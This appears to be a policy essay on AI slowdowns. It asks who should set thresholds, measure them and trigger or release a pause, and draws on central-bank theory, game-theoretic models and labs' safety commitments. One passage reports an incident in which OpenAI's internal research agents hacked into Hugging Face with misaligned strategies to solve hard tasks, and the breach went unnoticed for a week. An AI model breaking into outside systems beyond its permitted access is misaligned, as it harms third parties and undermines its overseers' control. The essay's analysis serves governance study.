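# Who should set AI slowdown targets and who should operate the brake

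## The parts of an AI slowdown and the difference between setting goals and choosing instruments

An AI slowdown is a deliberate limit on how fast developers improve frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters usually call this pacing, to distinguish it from a pause, which is a temporary halt to some defined part of development or deployment. During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported pacing. Many of the proposals would slow development only if AI becomes too dangerous or starts to improve faster than people can check it. Such proposals raise the practical questions of who states the condition, who checks whether it has been met, who orders the slowdown, and who decides that it is over.

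Central banking raises similar questions, and economists have argued about them since the 1970s. In many countries the elected government sets the goal, usually low inflation, and the central bank chooses the interest rate meant to achieve it. The theory behind that split and its record in practice may help with the design of an AI slowdown, but only once it is clear which decisions a slowdown involves.

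### Six functions, followed through one case

Suppose a country's legislature worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. It fears that models will soon improve faster than anyone can find their faults.

The country first needs a goal, meaning the outcome a slowdown should secure. For example, it might decide to tolerate at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of an AI accident on the scale of a war. This limit is the risk it will accept in return for the benefits of faster progress, and another country could reasonably choose a different one.

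Nobody can observe a one-in-ten-thousand chance, so the legislature also needs a threshold, which is a specific value of a chosen measure at which a slowdown is due. For example, a slowdown could be due when any company's model completes, without help, 80 of 100 research tasks that would each take a skilled engineer a week. Setting a threshold to meet the goal requires guessing how research skill relates to danger, and whoever makes that guess has a good deal of power over what happens later.

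The next part is measurement, which means finding out and certifying whether the threshold has been reached. For example, evaluators test an unreleased model at one company, and it completes 83 of 100 tasks. The company replies that six of the completed tasks had leaked into the training data. Without those six, the model has completed 77 of 94 tasks, which is fewer than 80 tasks but more than 80 percent. Someone has to choose between these two readings and certify whether the model reached the threshold.

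The trigger is the decision, or the automatic rule, that starts the slowdown. Under an automatic rule, the evaluators in effect order the slowdown when they issue their certificate, so they operate the brake as well as take the measurements. The legislature might prefer to have a separate body review the certified figure of 83, with the right to refuse a slowdown. The operator is the body that makes the trigger and release decisions.

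When the operator orders a slowdown, the companies must carry it out by refraining from something specific, such as starting any training run larger than their last one. Because the operator trains no models itself, its order has an effect only if the companies obey, and inspectors need a way to notice when they do not.

The last part is release, the decision that ends the slowdown. Reversing the trigger cannot work here, because the model that completed 83 tasks in March will still complete them in September. Release needs its own condition, perhaps evidence that the companies have learned to detect the faults that worried the legislature. It also needs a default for when the operator does nothing. If the order lapses after six months unless the operator renews it, a company that dislikes it can wait. But if the order stands until the operator lifts it, anyone who wants a permanent halt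 can get one by blocking that decision.

Earlier proposals contain several of these functions without always separating them. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a five-step scheme that begins with testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development activities, and other developers learn of the failure and pause too. A failed test is almost an automatic trigger, so it is very important who writes the test and who decides what counts as failing.

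### Who chooses the goal and who chooses the means

In 1994, when several countries were giving their central banks more independence, the economists Debelle and Fischer asked in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* whether a bank could have too much. They first distinguished two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence when it can choose what monetary policy should ultimately achieve, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose how to pursue its goals.

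Central banks differ in how much freedom they have over goals and methods. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because it chose its own methods but worked to an inflation goal spelled out in a contract with the government. The US Federal Reserve also chose its own methods, and its mandate was so vague that it largely chose its goals as well. A bank instructed to make the money stock grow at a fixed rate would have neither freedom, apart from some technical decisions about how to achieve that rate.

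Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to be free to choose their instruments but not their goals, because reducing inflation faster means losing more output. When a shock pushes inflation up, a central bank can raise interest rates sharply, which brings inflation down fast but deepens the recession, or it can move gradually and accept inflation for longer. When inflation was rising in 1991, the German central bank, the Bundesbank, could have prevented part of the inflation that followed by raising short-term rates to something like 15 percent. It chose a more gradual course, and the economy lost less output. Experts can estimate roughly how each course would affect inflation and jobs, but their expertise can't settle how many lost jobs are worth accepting to reduce inflation by a point.

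Their model makes the point exactly. The central bank tries to minimise a loss of the form

L = π² + μ(x − x*)²

where π is inflation (with a target of zero), x is output, x* is the level of output that society would like, and μ is the weight on output relative to inflation. A low μ yields low, steady inflation and output that swings more widely. A high μ does the reverse. Once somebody has fixed μ, finding the policy that makes L smallest is a job for specialists. Choosing μ means choosing which kind of instability people will live with, and in a democracy that looks like a job for politicians. Debelle and Fischer conclude that the bank should receive clearly specified goals, answer for achieving them, and be free in its choice of means.

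They also think that specialists running a central bank are likely to become too conservative if they don't answer to elected representatives, and to sacrifice too much output to fight inflation. The same could happen at an AI safety body. If its officials take the blame for every accident and get no credit for a medicine that arrives two years sooner, they will probably brake too often.

The evidence for the trade-off is weaker than the argument requires. Debelle and Fischer found no sign of it in their regressions across industrialised countries, so they relied on theory and a comparison of Germany with the United States. In the disinflations of the early 1980s, Germany lost output equal to about 3.6 percent of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, while the United States lost about 1.8 percent, although the Bundesbank had the more formidable reputation. A comparison of two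 countries is weak evidence, and there are no comparable data for AI. The belief that speed and safety conflict in AI rests on argument and a few incidents.

At the time of the 1994 paper, the Bank of England still followed the Treasury's orders. A new government changed that in May 1997, and the Bank of England Act 1998 put the change into law. The Act gives the Bank the objective of price stability. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, sets the numerical target for price stability, which since late 2003 has been a 2 percent annual rise in consumer prices. A Monetary Policy Committee votes on the interest rate. Five of its nine members are Bank officials, and the Chancellor appoints the other four from outside.

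If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target in either direction, the Governor of the Bank must write an open letter to the Chancellor. The letter must explain why inflation moved, what the committee is doing about it, and how long the return to target should take. The Governor sent the first such letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent. The Governor only has to explain the miss publicly and does not lose the job over it. The Treasury also has a formal power to override the operator's decision by giving the Bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances.

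Set beside the imagined AI case, the British arrangement divides the work like this:

| Function | Imagined AI slowdown | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Legislature: a tolerated yearly risk | Parliament: price stability |
| Threshold | Legislature: 80 of 100 research tasks | Chancellor: a 2 percent target, though no fixed value obliges the committee to raise rates |
| Measurement | Evaluators inside the companies | Office for National Statistics |
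| Trigger | Operator's order | Committee vote |
| Carrying out | Companies, under inspection | The Bank, through the rate it pays commercial banks |
| Release | Operator, on separate evidence | The same committee, by the same kind of vote |

The rows match only roughly. The committee adjusts its rate in small steps several times a year, based on its own forecast, and can correct a mistake at the next meeting. An AI operator might give one large order in a decade. The Bank acts largely through its own dealings with commercial banks, while the AI operator would have to make private companies stop doing something profitable. There is a settled method for measuring consumer prices but none for measuring how dangerous a model is. Britain can run its own monetary policy whatever other countries do, but a slowdown in one country may achieve little if developers elsewhere carry on.

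The monetary comparison is an analogy, and it needs to be tested function by function before anyone relies on it. Even the usual reason for delegating may not carry over. Economists recommended independent central banks largely to solve time inconsistency, where the plan that is best to announce is no longer the best to follow when the time comes. Promises to slow AI may or may not have this problem.

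### The debate of 2026

By the summer of 2026, US officials were already holding back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Its rival OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the frontier as a whole. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages every company and country from slowing alone, and that the world lacks such tools.

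The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz admired the drafting because people could sign without agreeing on how grave the danger is or whether the time to act has come. That surely helped to gather names, but it also means that the signatures reveal little about which goal or threshold the signatories would accept. The letter also does not specify who should operate the brake.

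Earlier in July, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* traces the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI first treated the episode as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not learn of the breach until a week later. This delay matters for measurement because if a developer can miss a break-in by its own agents for a week, its word alone is a weak basis for certifying that no model has crossed a threshold.

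In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those in the July incident, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Model training would continue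 throughout, with enough time for companies to make each model safe and for the evaluators to confirm it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said they agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, and on 14 September he added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). By November the White House had nonetheless issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Amodei had also set out five principles for legislation by then.

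### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown mainly argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Trump said that the United States leads and should keep leading, because "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would let China overtake, and that Congress would lose the race if it rushed into emergency regulation. He called that loss a threat to every American and wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Trump also said that the warnings were exaggerated and that people were predicting things that would not happen.

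David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, wrote instead that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, since a seriously damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous liability.

The companies say competition, more than a lack of permission, keeps them from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which no company can brake alone. A company that did would lose customers to the others while the frontier kept moving, and the public would be hardly any safer. Sacks has a stronger case about motives. Karpf, who favours regulation, also points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic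 was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. A leader may gain from a rule that holds its pursuers back. That is a good reason not to let companies write the threshold, but it does not show that there should be no threshold.

The China argument is harder to answer, because it depends on what another government would do. Even Amodei accepts much of it. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He and the President disagree about how large the danger is, which evidence could in principle settle, and about how much danger to accept for a lead over China.

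That second disagreement has the same form as the choice of μ. By Debelle and Fischer's reasoning, it belongs to elected politicians, and in September 2026 the most powerful of them opposed a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive, and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. Under the central bank's division of labour, the goal-setter may decline to set a goal, and the operator then has no slowdown to run, however well its independence is protected.

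## Finding out whether a promise to slow down would be broken

Suppose a government sets a goal and announces that its AI companies will have to stop when a model reaches the threshold. The announcement is useful only if people expect the government to follow through. Governments abandon their plans for many reasons, and in the 1970s economists identified one that can apply even when nobody is weak, dishonest or short-sighted.

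### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains the problem with an example about flooding. A government would prefer that nobody build on a certain flood plain, but if people do build houses there, it will want to protect them with expensive dams and levees. It can announce that it will never build any, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere and no dams or levees would be needed. But people can predict that the government will want to protect the houses once they are built. So they build, the army's engineers put up the dams, and the government ends up with the result it was trying to avoid, even though it made a sensible choice at every step.

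Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided each case at that point would refuse the patent. Inventors who expected this would invent less.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given what people have already done and that policymakers will choose the same way later. A consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan because it ignores how people's expectations of later policy affect what they do now. In their two-period model, the consistent policy is also the best plan only if people's early decisions don't depend on the later policy or don't affect the objective. A promise to slow down AI that doesn't change anyone's behaviour therefore can't be time-inconsistent, though it may have other problems.

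They also insist that the fault is not myopia, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Later accounts often blur this distinction. In *Central Bank Independence and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, a speech given as a governor of the US Federal Reserve, Kugler (2024) used the term for an elected government's wish to lower unemployment now and worry less about inflation later. Such impatience makes the problem worse, but even patient politicians would build the dams.

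### The gain from breaking a believed promise

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put numbers on the temptation. Their government wants to minimise a loss

L = aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they signed contracts and bought bonds. The weight a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much the government gains when inflation turns out higher than people expected. Surprise inflation can raise employment for a while, and it shrinks the real value of government debt. With about $1 trillion of US public debt outstanding in 1981, one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth roughly $10 billion to the government.

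If the government has discretion, it chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it takes πᵉ as fixed. At the margin, more inflation adds aπ to the loss and subtracts b, so the government raises inflation until aπ = b, which gives π = b/a. People can work this out too, so they expect b/a. Surprise inflation is then zero, and the loss is b²/(2a).

If the government can bind itself and people believe it, expected and actual inflation move together and no surprise is possible. The best it can do is to choose zero inflation, and the loss is zero. But suppose that people expect zero and the government then chooses freely. It picks b/a again, and the loss is b²/(2a) − b²/a, or −b²/(2a), which is a gain. With a = 1 and b = 2, the outcomes are:

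| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Believed promise, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believed promise, broken | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The government does better by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Everyone can see this, so nobody believes the promise, and the government ends up with the outcome in the top row. It would be better off if it were unable to break the promise. Barro and Gordon call the gain from breaking the promise instead of keeping it the "temptation". Here the temptation is 2, and it grows with the square of b, so doubling b to 4 raises it to 8.

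They then asked whether fear of losing its reputation could make the government keep its promise. Suppose that people respond to a breach by expecting discretion for one period. The government then loses 2 in the next period, which matters slightly less to it than the 2 it gains today, so it would break a promise of zero inflation. A less ambitious promise can be credible. If the government values the next period at 0.9 of this one, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.1. The same reasoning suggests that people might believe a promise of a modest slowdown when they would not believe a promise to stop completely.

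### A broken pause promise

The country whose legislature set its threshold at 80 of 100 research tasks promises to stop its companies as soon as any model reaches that threshold. A rival country has been planning a crash programme to catch up and must decide now whether to start building. If the rival believes the promise, it shelves the programme because it no longer fears being left far behind. That is worth 8 to the first country, in whatever unit it uses to add up money and safety. The progress it loses by stopping will be worth 5 in the same unit.

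A year later a model completes 83 tasks. The rival has lost a year of construction, and nothing the promising country does now will give that year back. These are the promising country's payoffs:

| | Rival held back | Rival went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 3 | −5 |
| Country carries on | 8 | 0 |

Whatever the rival did, the country now gains 5 by carrying on. The rival could see this a year earlier, so it never shelved the programme. As a result, the country gets 0. If the country had been unable to carry on, it would have got 3.

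The legislature may have been sincere when it made the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe. To believe the promise, the rival has to judge what the legislature will want in a year, and sincerity today is poor evidence of that.

The figures are invented, and the result depends on one assumption, that the rival can't quickly recover what it gave up. If the rival could restart within weeks, breaking the promise might be worth only 2 to the country instead of 8. Keeping the promise, worth 3, would then be the better choice, and no one would need to enforce it.

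### Four situations that look alike

A country may continue past its own threshold for any of four reasons. These are hard for an outsider to tell apart, but they require different remedies.

The case just described is an example of time inconsistency. The country has the same goal and the same information as when it made the promise, but the rival has already held back. An independent operator solves this problem. The legislature can hand the decision to officials who are instructed to stop at 80 tasks and who neither profit from faster progress nor take the blame for losing it, so they have no reason to count the 5. If the rival can see that, it believes the promise, and the country gets its 3. Debelle and Fischer point out that economists first used time inconsistency to argue for a fixed rule, which needs no independent body. An automatic trigger could also solve the problem here, because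 it too takes the choice away from the people who would be tempted to break the promise.

In a race between two countries, the difficulty is what the rival will do. Suppose both countries face the payoffs in the table. Each gets 3 if both stop and 0 if neither does, while a country that carries on alone gets 8 and leaves the other with −5. With these payoffs, a rival that is certain the first country will stop does best by carrying on. So if the first country appoints an operator that is sure to stop on schedule, and the rival knows this, the rival carries on and the first country gets −5.

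Asking both countries to appoint such operators would move the dilemma from stopping to appointing. Each government would first have to decide whether to appoint one, and that decision has the same payoffs as the decision to stop. If only one government appoints an operator, it gets −5 and the other gets 8, so neither has a reason to go first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a less stark race between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms can race or pace themselves to safety research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, either can persist. In one example from this middle range, both firms would earn more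 if both paced. Yet a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once, a small loss but enough to stop it from slowing down alone.

A visible operator might help in that middle range, where a rival would stop if it were sure the other side would too. It could reassure the rival about the first country's intentions but not the first country about the rival's, and each side needs both assurances before it gives up its lead. Secrecy makes reassurance harder. Fudenberg and Koh also considered the case where firms can hide their internal models for a fixed time before deployment, and found that in part of the middle range pacing survives only if that delay is short enough.

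Each side in a race therefore needs to see whether the other has stopped, and to have time to respond if it hasn't. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled an agreement to pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. When the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has been learning mostly from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarts later needs less time, and by month 24 it needs under six months. The agreement holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that is until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These dates depend on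 assumed payoffs and lags, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the specific months. Making a domestic operator more independent would not by itself lengthen the response time or make monitoring cheaper.

Disagreement about the goal is a separate problem from time inconsistency. Suppose that voters replace the government before the threshold arrives, and the new one puts the loss from stopping at 10. It then values the promise at −2 even if everyone keeps it. A government facing time inconsistency would have liked someone to hold it to its promise, whereas this one wishes its predecessor had never made it. Kugler likewise treats the alternation of parties with different preferences as a separate source of instability. An independent operator could hold the new government to the old goal, but the theory of time inconsistency doesn't justify protecting one side of a political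 dispute in this way.

Public debate tends to conflate these problems. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, profit motives and President Trump's opposition together as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, although competition produces a race and the President's opposition is mainly a disagreement about the goal.

Finally, a government may change its mind honestly because it has learned something. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how easily this could happen. In its scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year, before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even with all computing power devoted to safety research, reducing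 the danger to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research turns out to be less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A regulator that discovers this has to give up one of them, even if it has no temptation to do so.

An operator with rigid instructions would do harm in that case. Writing the promise so that it depends on the evidence would avoid this. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that a rule can require different responses to different circumstances, if policymakers fix those responses in advance. Barro and Gordon's ideal rule also responds to b once the government can observe it. Inflation rises when b is high and falls when b is low, but still averages zero. In their model, the fear of losing its reputation is not enough to make a government follow that rule. The best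 rule that reputation can enforce responds to b in the same way, but with higher average inflation.

A government that merely wants to carry on will also say that it has new evidence. The developer that complained of six leaked tasks may have been right, but it had a lot to gain from the complaint. Its complaint would deserve more trust if the rules for handling leaked tasks had existed before the test. Evidence that becomes relevant only once a stop is due deserves closer scrutiny.

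### Who acts on the promise

The inflation model works because millions of people sign wage contracts and buy bonds based on the inflation they expect. It is less obvious who would make similar decisions based on whether they expect a promise to slow down AI to be kept.

Rival developers are the natural candidates, but they may not hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, when the leader slows down, the firm behind keeps racing until it draws level, and both firms pace only after that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. It draws a similar contrast between a front-runner, which can pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners. So the 8 in the example is most plausible when the rival is nearly level, or when it runs its programme mainly out of fear. A rival that wants the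 technology for its own sake will treat the promise, if it believes it, as a chance to catch up.

Investors, by contrast, seem to respond to talk of a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026. On the Monday, before any agreed slowdown had begun, the chipmaker Nvidia fell by more than 3 percent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, investors were starting to separate the companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that people who finance computing power form expectations about a pause.

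Those expectations could change what a pause costs. If investors expect the government to stop development at the threshold, they will finance fewer data centres, and a stop will leave less equipment idle. If they expect it to back down, they will build more, and at the threshold the government will face lenders, workers and towns that depend on the building boom, much as it would face the owners of houses on the flood plain. Investors' disbelief would then have helped to raise the cost of stopping, which might be 9 instead of 5, and even a country whose rival had held back would lose by keeping its promise.

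Legislators may be the closest match to the model. A company that promises to stop at a threshold gives them a reason to put off writing a law. If the company then carries on past the threshold, the legislature can't respond quickly because laws take time to pass. For the company, the 8 represents the regulation it avoided in the meantime. It is unclear how far legislators should rely on such promises, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers lacked clear, binding commitments to halt.

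### Why the temptation may peak at the threshold

The threshold marks a point where models are becoming dangerous, and often where they become most useful for building better ones. In Gan's scenario, AI at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, and makes half of that progress in about the last three months. A three-month pause near the start would therefore give up very little capability, while the same pause near the end would give up about half of the total gain.

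Barro and Gordon found something similar in monetary policy. The gain from surprise inflation is largest in wars and recessions, when governments also care least about the future, so a promise to keep inflation low is weakest when it matters most. A government that had just learned a rival was close to its own threshold would be in a similar position. Companies face their own pressure, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large public share offerings in 2026, although OpenAI said it would hold off that year.

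A developer that expects its next model to destroy its own business has a selfish reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, once the risk is high enough, a leading developer gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The temptation to break a promise to slow down is therefore strongest at the threshold only if the developer would bear a small part of the harm or doubts that the harm is real. Both conditions seem common enough to plan for, and the promise is easier to keep if the developer itself is afraid of crossing the threshold.

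### Objections

Some economists think the theory is too cynical about politicians. In *Central Bank Independence*, Goodhart (1993) called the idea that governments pump up the economy before elections largely mythical. He recalled that in 1981 and 1982 the Bank of England, left to itself, might have run a looser policy than ministers chose. This is a good reason to doubt that politicians always give way, and to lower estimates of how large the temptation is. But the mechanism doesn't depend on cynical politicians, because Kydland and Prescott assumed a government that pursues an agreed social objective. The objection does show that the 5 in the example needs evidence. If stopping would do a particular government very little harm, that can explain why it keeps its word without an independent operator.

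Goodhart also warned that people stop believing a rule that allows no exceptions in an emergency. A promise to stop whatever happens, even if a hostile state is about to take the lead, may be less credible than one with a narrow exception. This is another reason to state the exceptions in advance.

A further objection is that governments and large companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they will protect their reputations by keeping a promise even when breaking it would benefit them now. The pause example allows a rough test. If breaking the promise loses the rival's trust for only one later round, the country gains 5 now and gives up 3 later, so it breaks the promise. If trust never returns, the country compares 8 now and nothing afterwards with 3 in every round. It then keeps its promise if it values each round at least 0.625 times as much as the round before. That figure reflects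 both impatience and the chance that there will be no further round, so a government that sees only an even chance of another round will break its promise.

Reputation does least to hold players to a promise when they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a last-round breach afterwards, so the promise fails in that round, and by the same logic in each round before it. Barro and Gordon add that the promise need not fail in every round if the public is unsure what the policymaker wants. Still, people who believe that whoever passes the threshold first will dominate afterwards are describing something close to a last round, so on their view a good reputation offers little protection against a broken promise.

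### Questions to ask of a promise

1. Who is doing something different now because they expect the promiser to stop? If nobody is, the promise has no time inconsistency to cure.
2. Could those people change course quickly if the promiser carried on? If so, breaking the promise gains little, and it may hold without help.
3. If the goal and the evidence stay the same, will the promiser still prefer to carry on when the threshold arrives? If so, the problem is time inconsistency, and a rule or an independent operator can help.
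4. If rivals were certain that the promiser would stop, would they stop too or pull ahead? If they would pull ahead, it is in a race, and needs an agreement that each side can check and enforce.
5. Would the people likely to hold office at the threshold have made this promise themselves? If not, the dispute is about the goal and belongs in politics.
6. Which findings would justify carrying on, and did the promiser publish them before others relied on its word? If it did not, nobody will be able to tell an honest change of mind from an excuse.

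## What became of earlier AI promises to stop or slow

The best-known promise to stop AI development under stated conditions was in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Other promises remained formally in place, and the situation one of them was written for arose in the summer of 2026. The record is short, but in each case we can ask whether the promiser went back on its word, reacted to rivals, or changed its mind for a good reason.

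### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and set safety and security measures for each level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these measures had to keep risk at an acceptable level, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic set the threshold and ran the tests, and it would have started and ended any pause itself.

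Anthropic widened the exceptions to its commitment before dropping it. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. By version 2.2, in May 2025, an emergency was no longer required. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

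Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pause commitment. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic undertook instead to publish safety roadmaps and to release risk reports every three to six months. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* points out that a delay is still possible but now requires Anthropic's own leaders to judge both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first judgment is hard to make in a close race, so the policy is least likely to produce a delay when competition is fiercest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July and still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

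Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as drawing on lessons from more than two years of using the policy, including that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

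People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at the company writing in a personal capacity, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post concedes that people easily got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

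The written policy supports Anthropic, although the conversations support its critics. Anthropic's main reasons for the revision concern rivals and missing laws, so it was mostly responding to rivals. But it had rivals in 2023 too, and could have made the pause depend on them from the start. Recruits may have the best grounds for complaint. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many of Anthropic's hires had joined because of some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the pause commitment had already worked for the company before it withdrew that commitment. This resembles time inconsistency, although nobody has shown how many recruits relied on this promise.

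Anthropic still makes conditional promises. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no measurable trigger, so nobody outside the company could tell when it required Anthropic to stop.

### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

In the version of its Preparedness Framework dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

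OpenAI broke no promise by adding this clause, and because it has to announce any use of the clause, using it quietly would be a clear breach. But if several companies have similar clauses, each may lower its standards to just above those of the most careless developer without breaking its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way.

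### What the companies had actually promised

That assessment, the most systematic reading of such documents, first appeared in December 2025. Six researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ran from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary commitment), and firm wording earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

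Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best provision found anywhere in the industry on every criterion would have scored 54. On the criterion that matters most here, a clear policy to put development on hold when safeguards fall short, no company scored above 50 percent. Four reached that level, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. The four leaders had promised rather different things:

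| Company | What it would do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at its highest threshold | Nothing about withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Pause training of more capable models, and withdraw a model as a last resort | Softer wording for models in use |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the harm |
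| xAI | Possibly shut the system down for a time | Only for risks that are "material and unjustifiable" |

Under Meta's wording, a dangerous model might not cross the threshold if a competitor's model could do the same damage, so the threshold depends partly on how far competitors have advanced.

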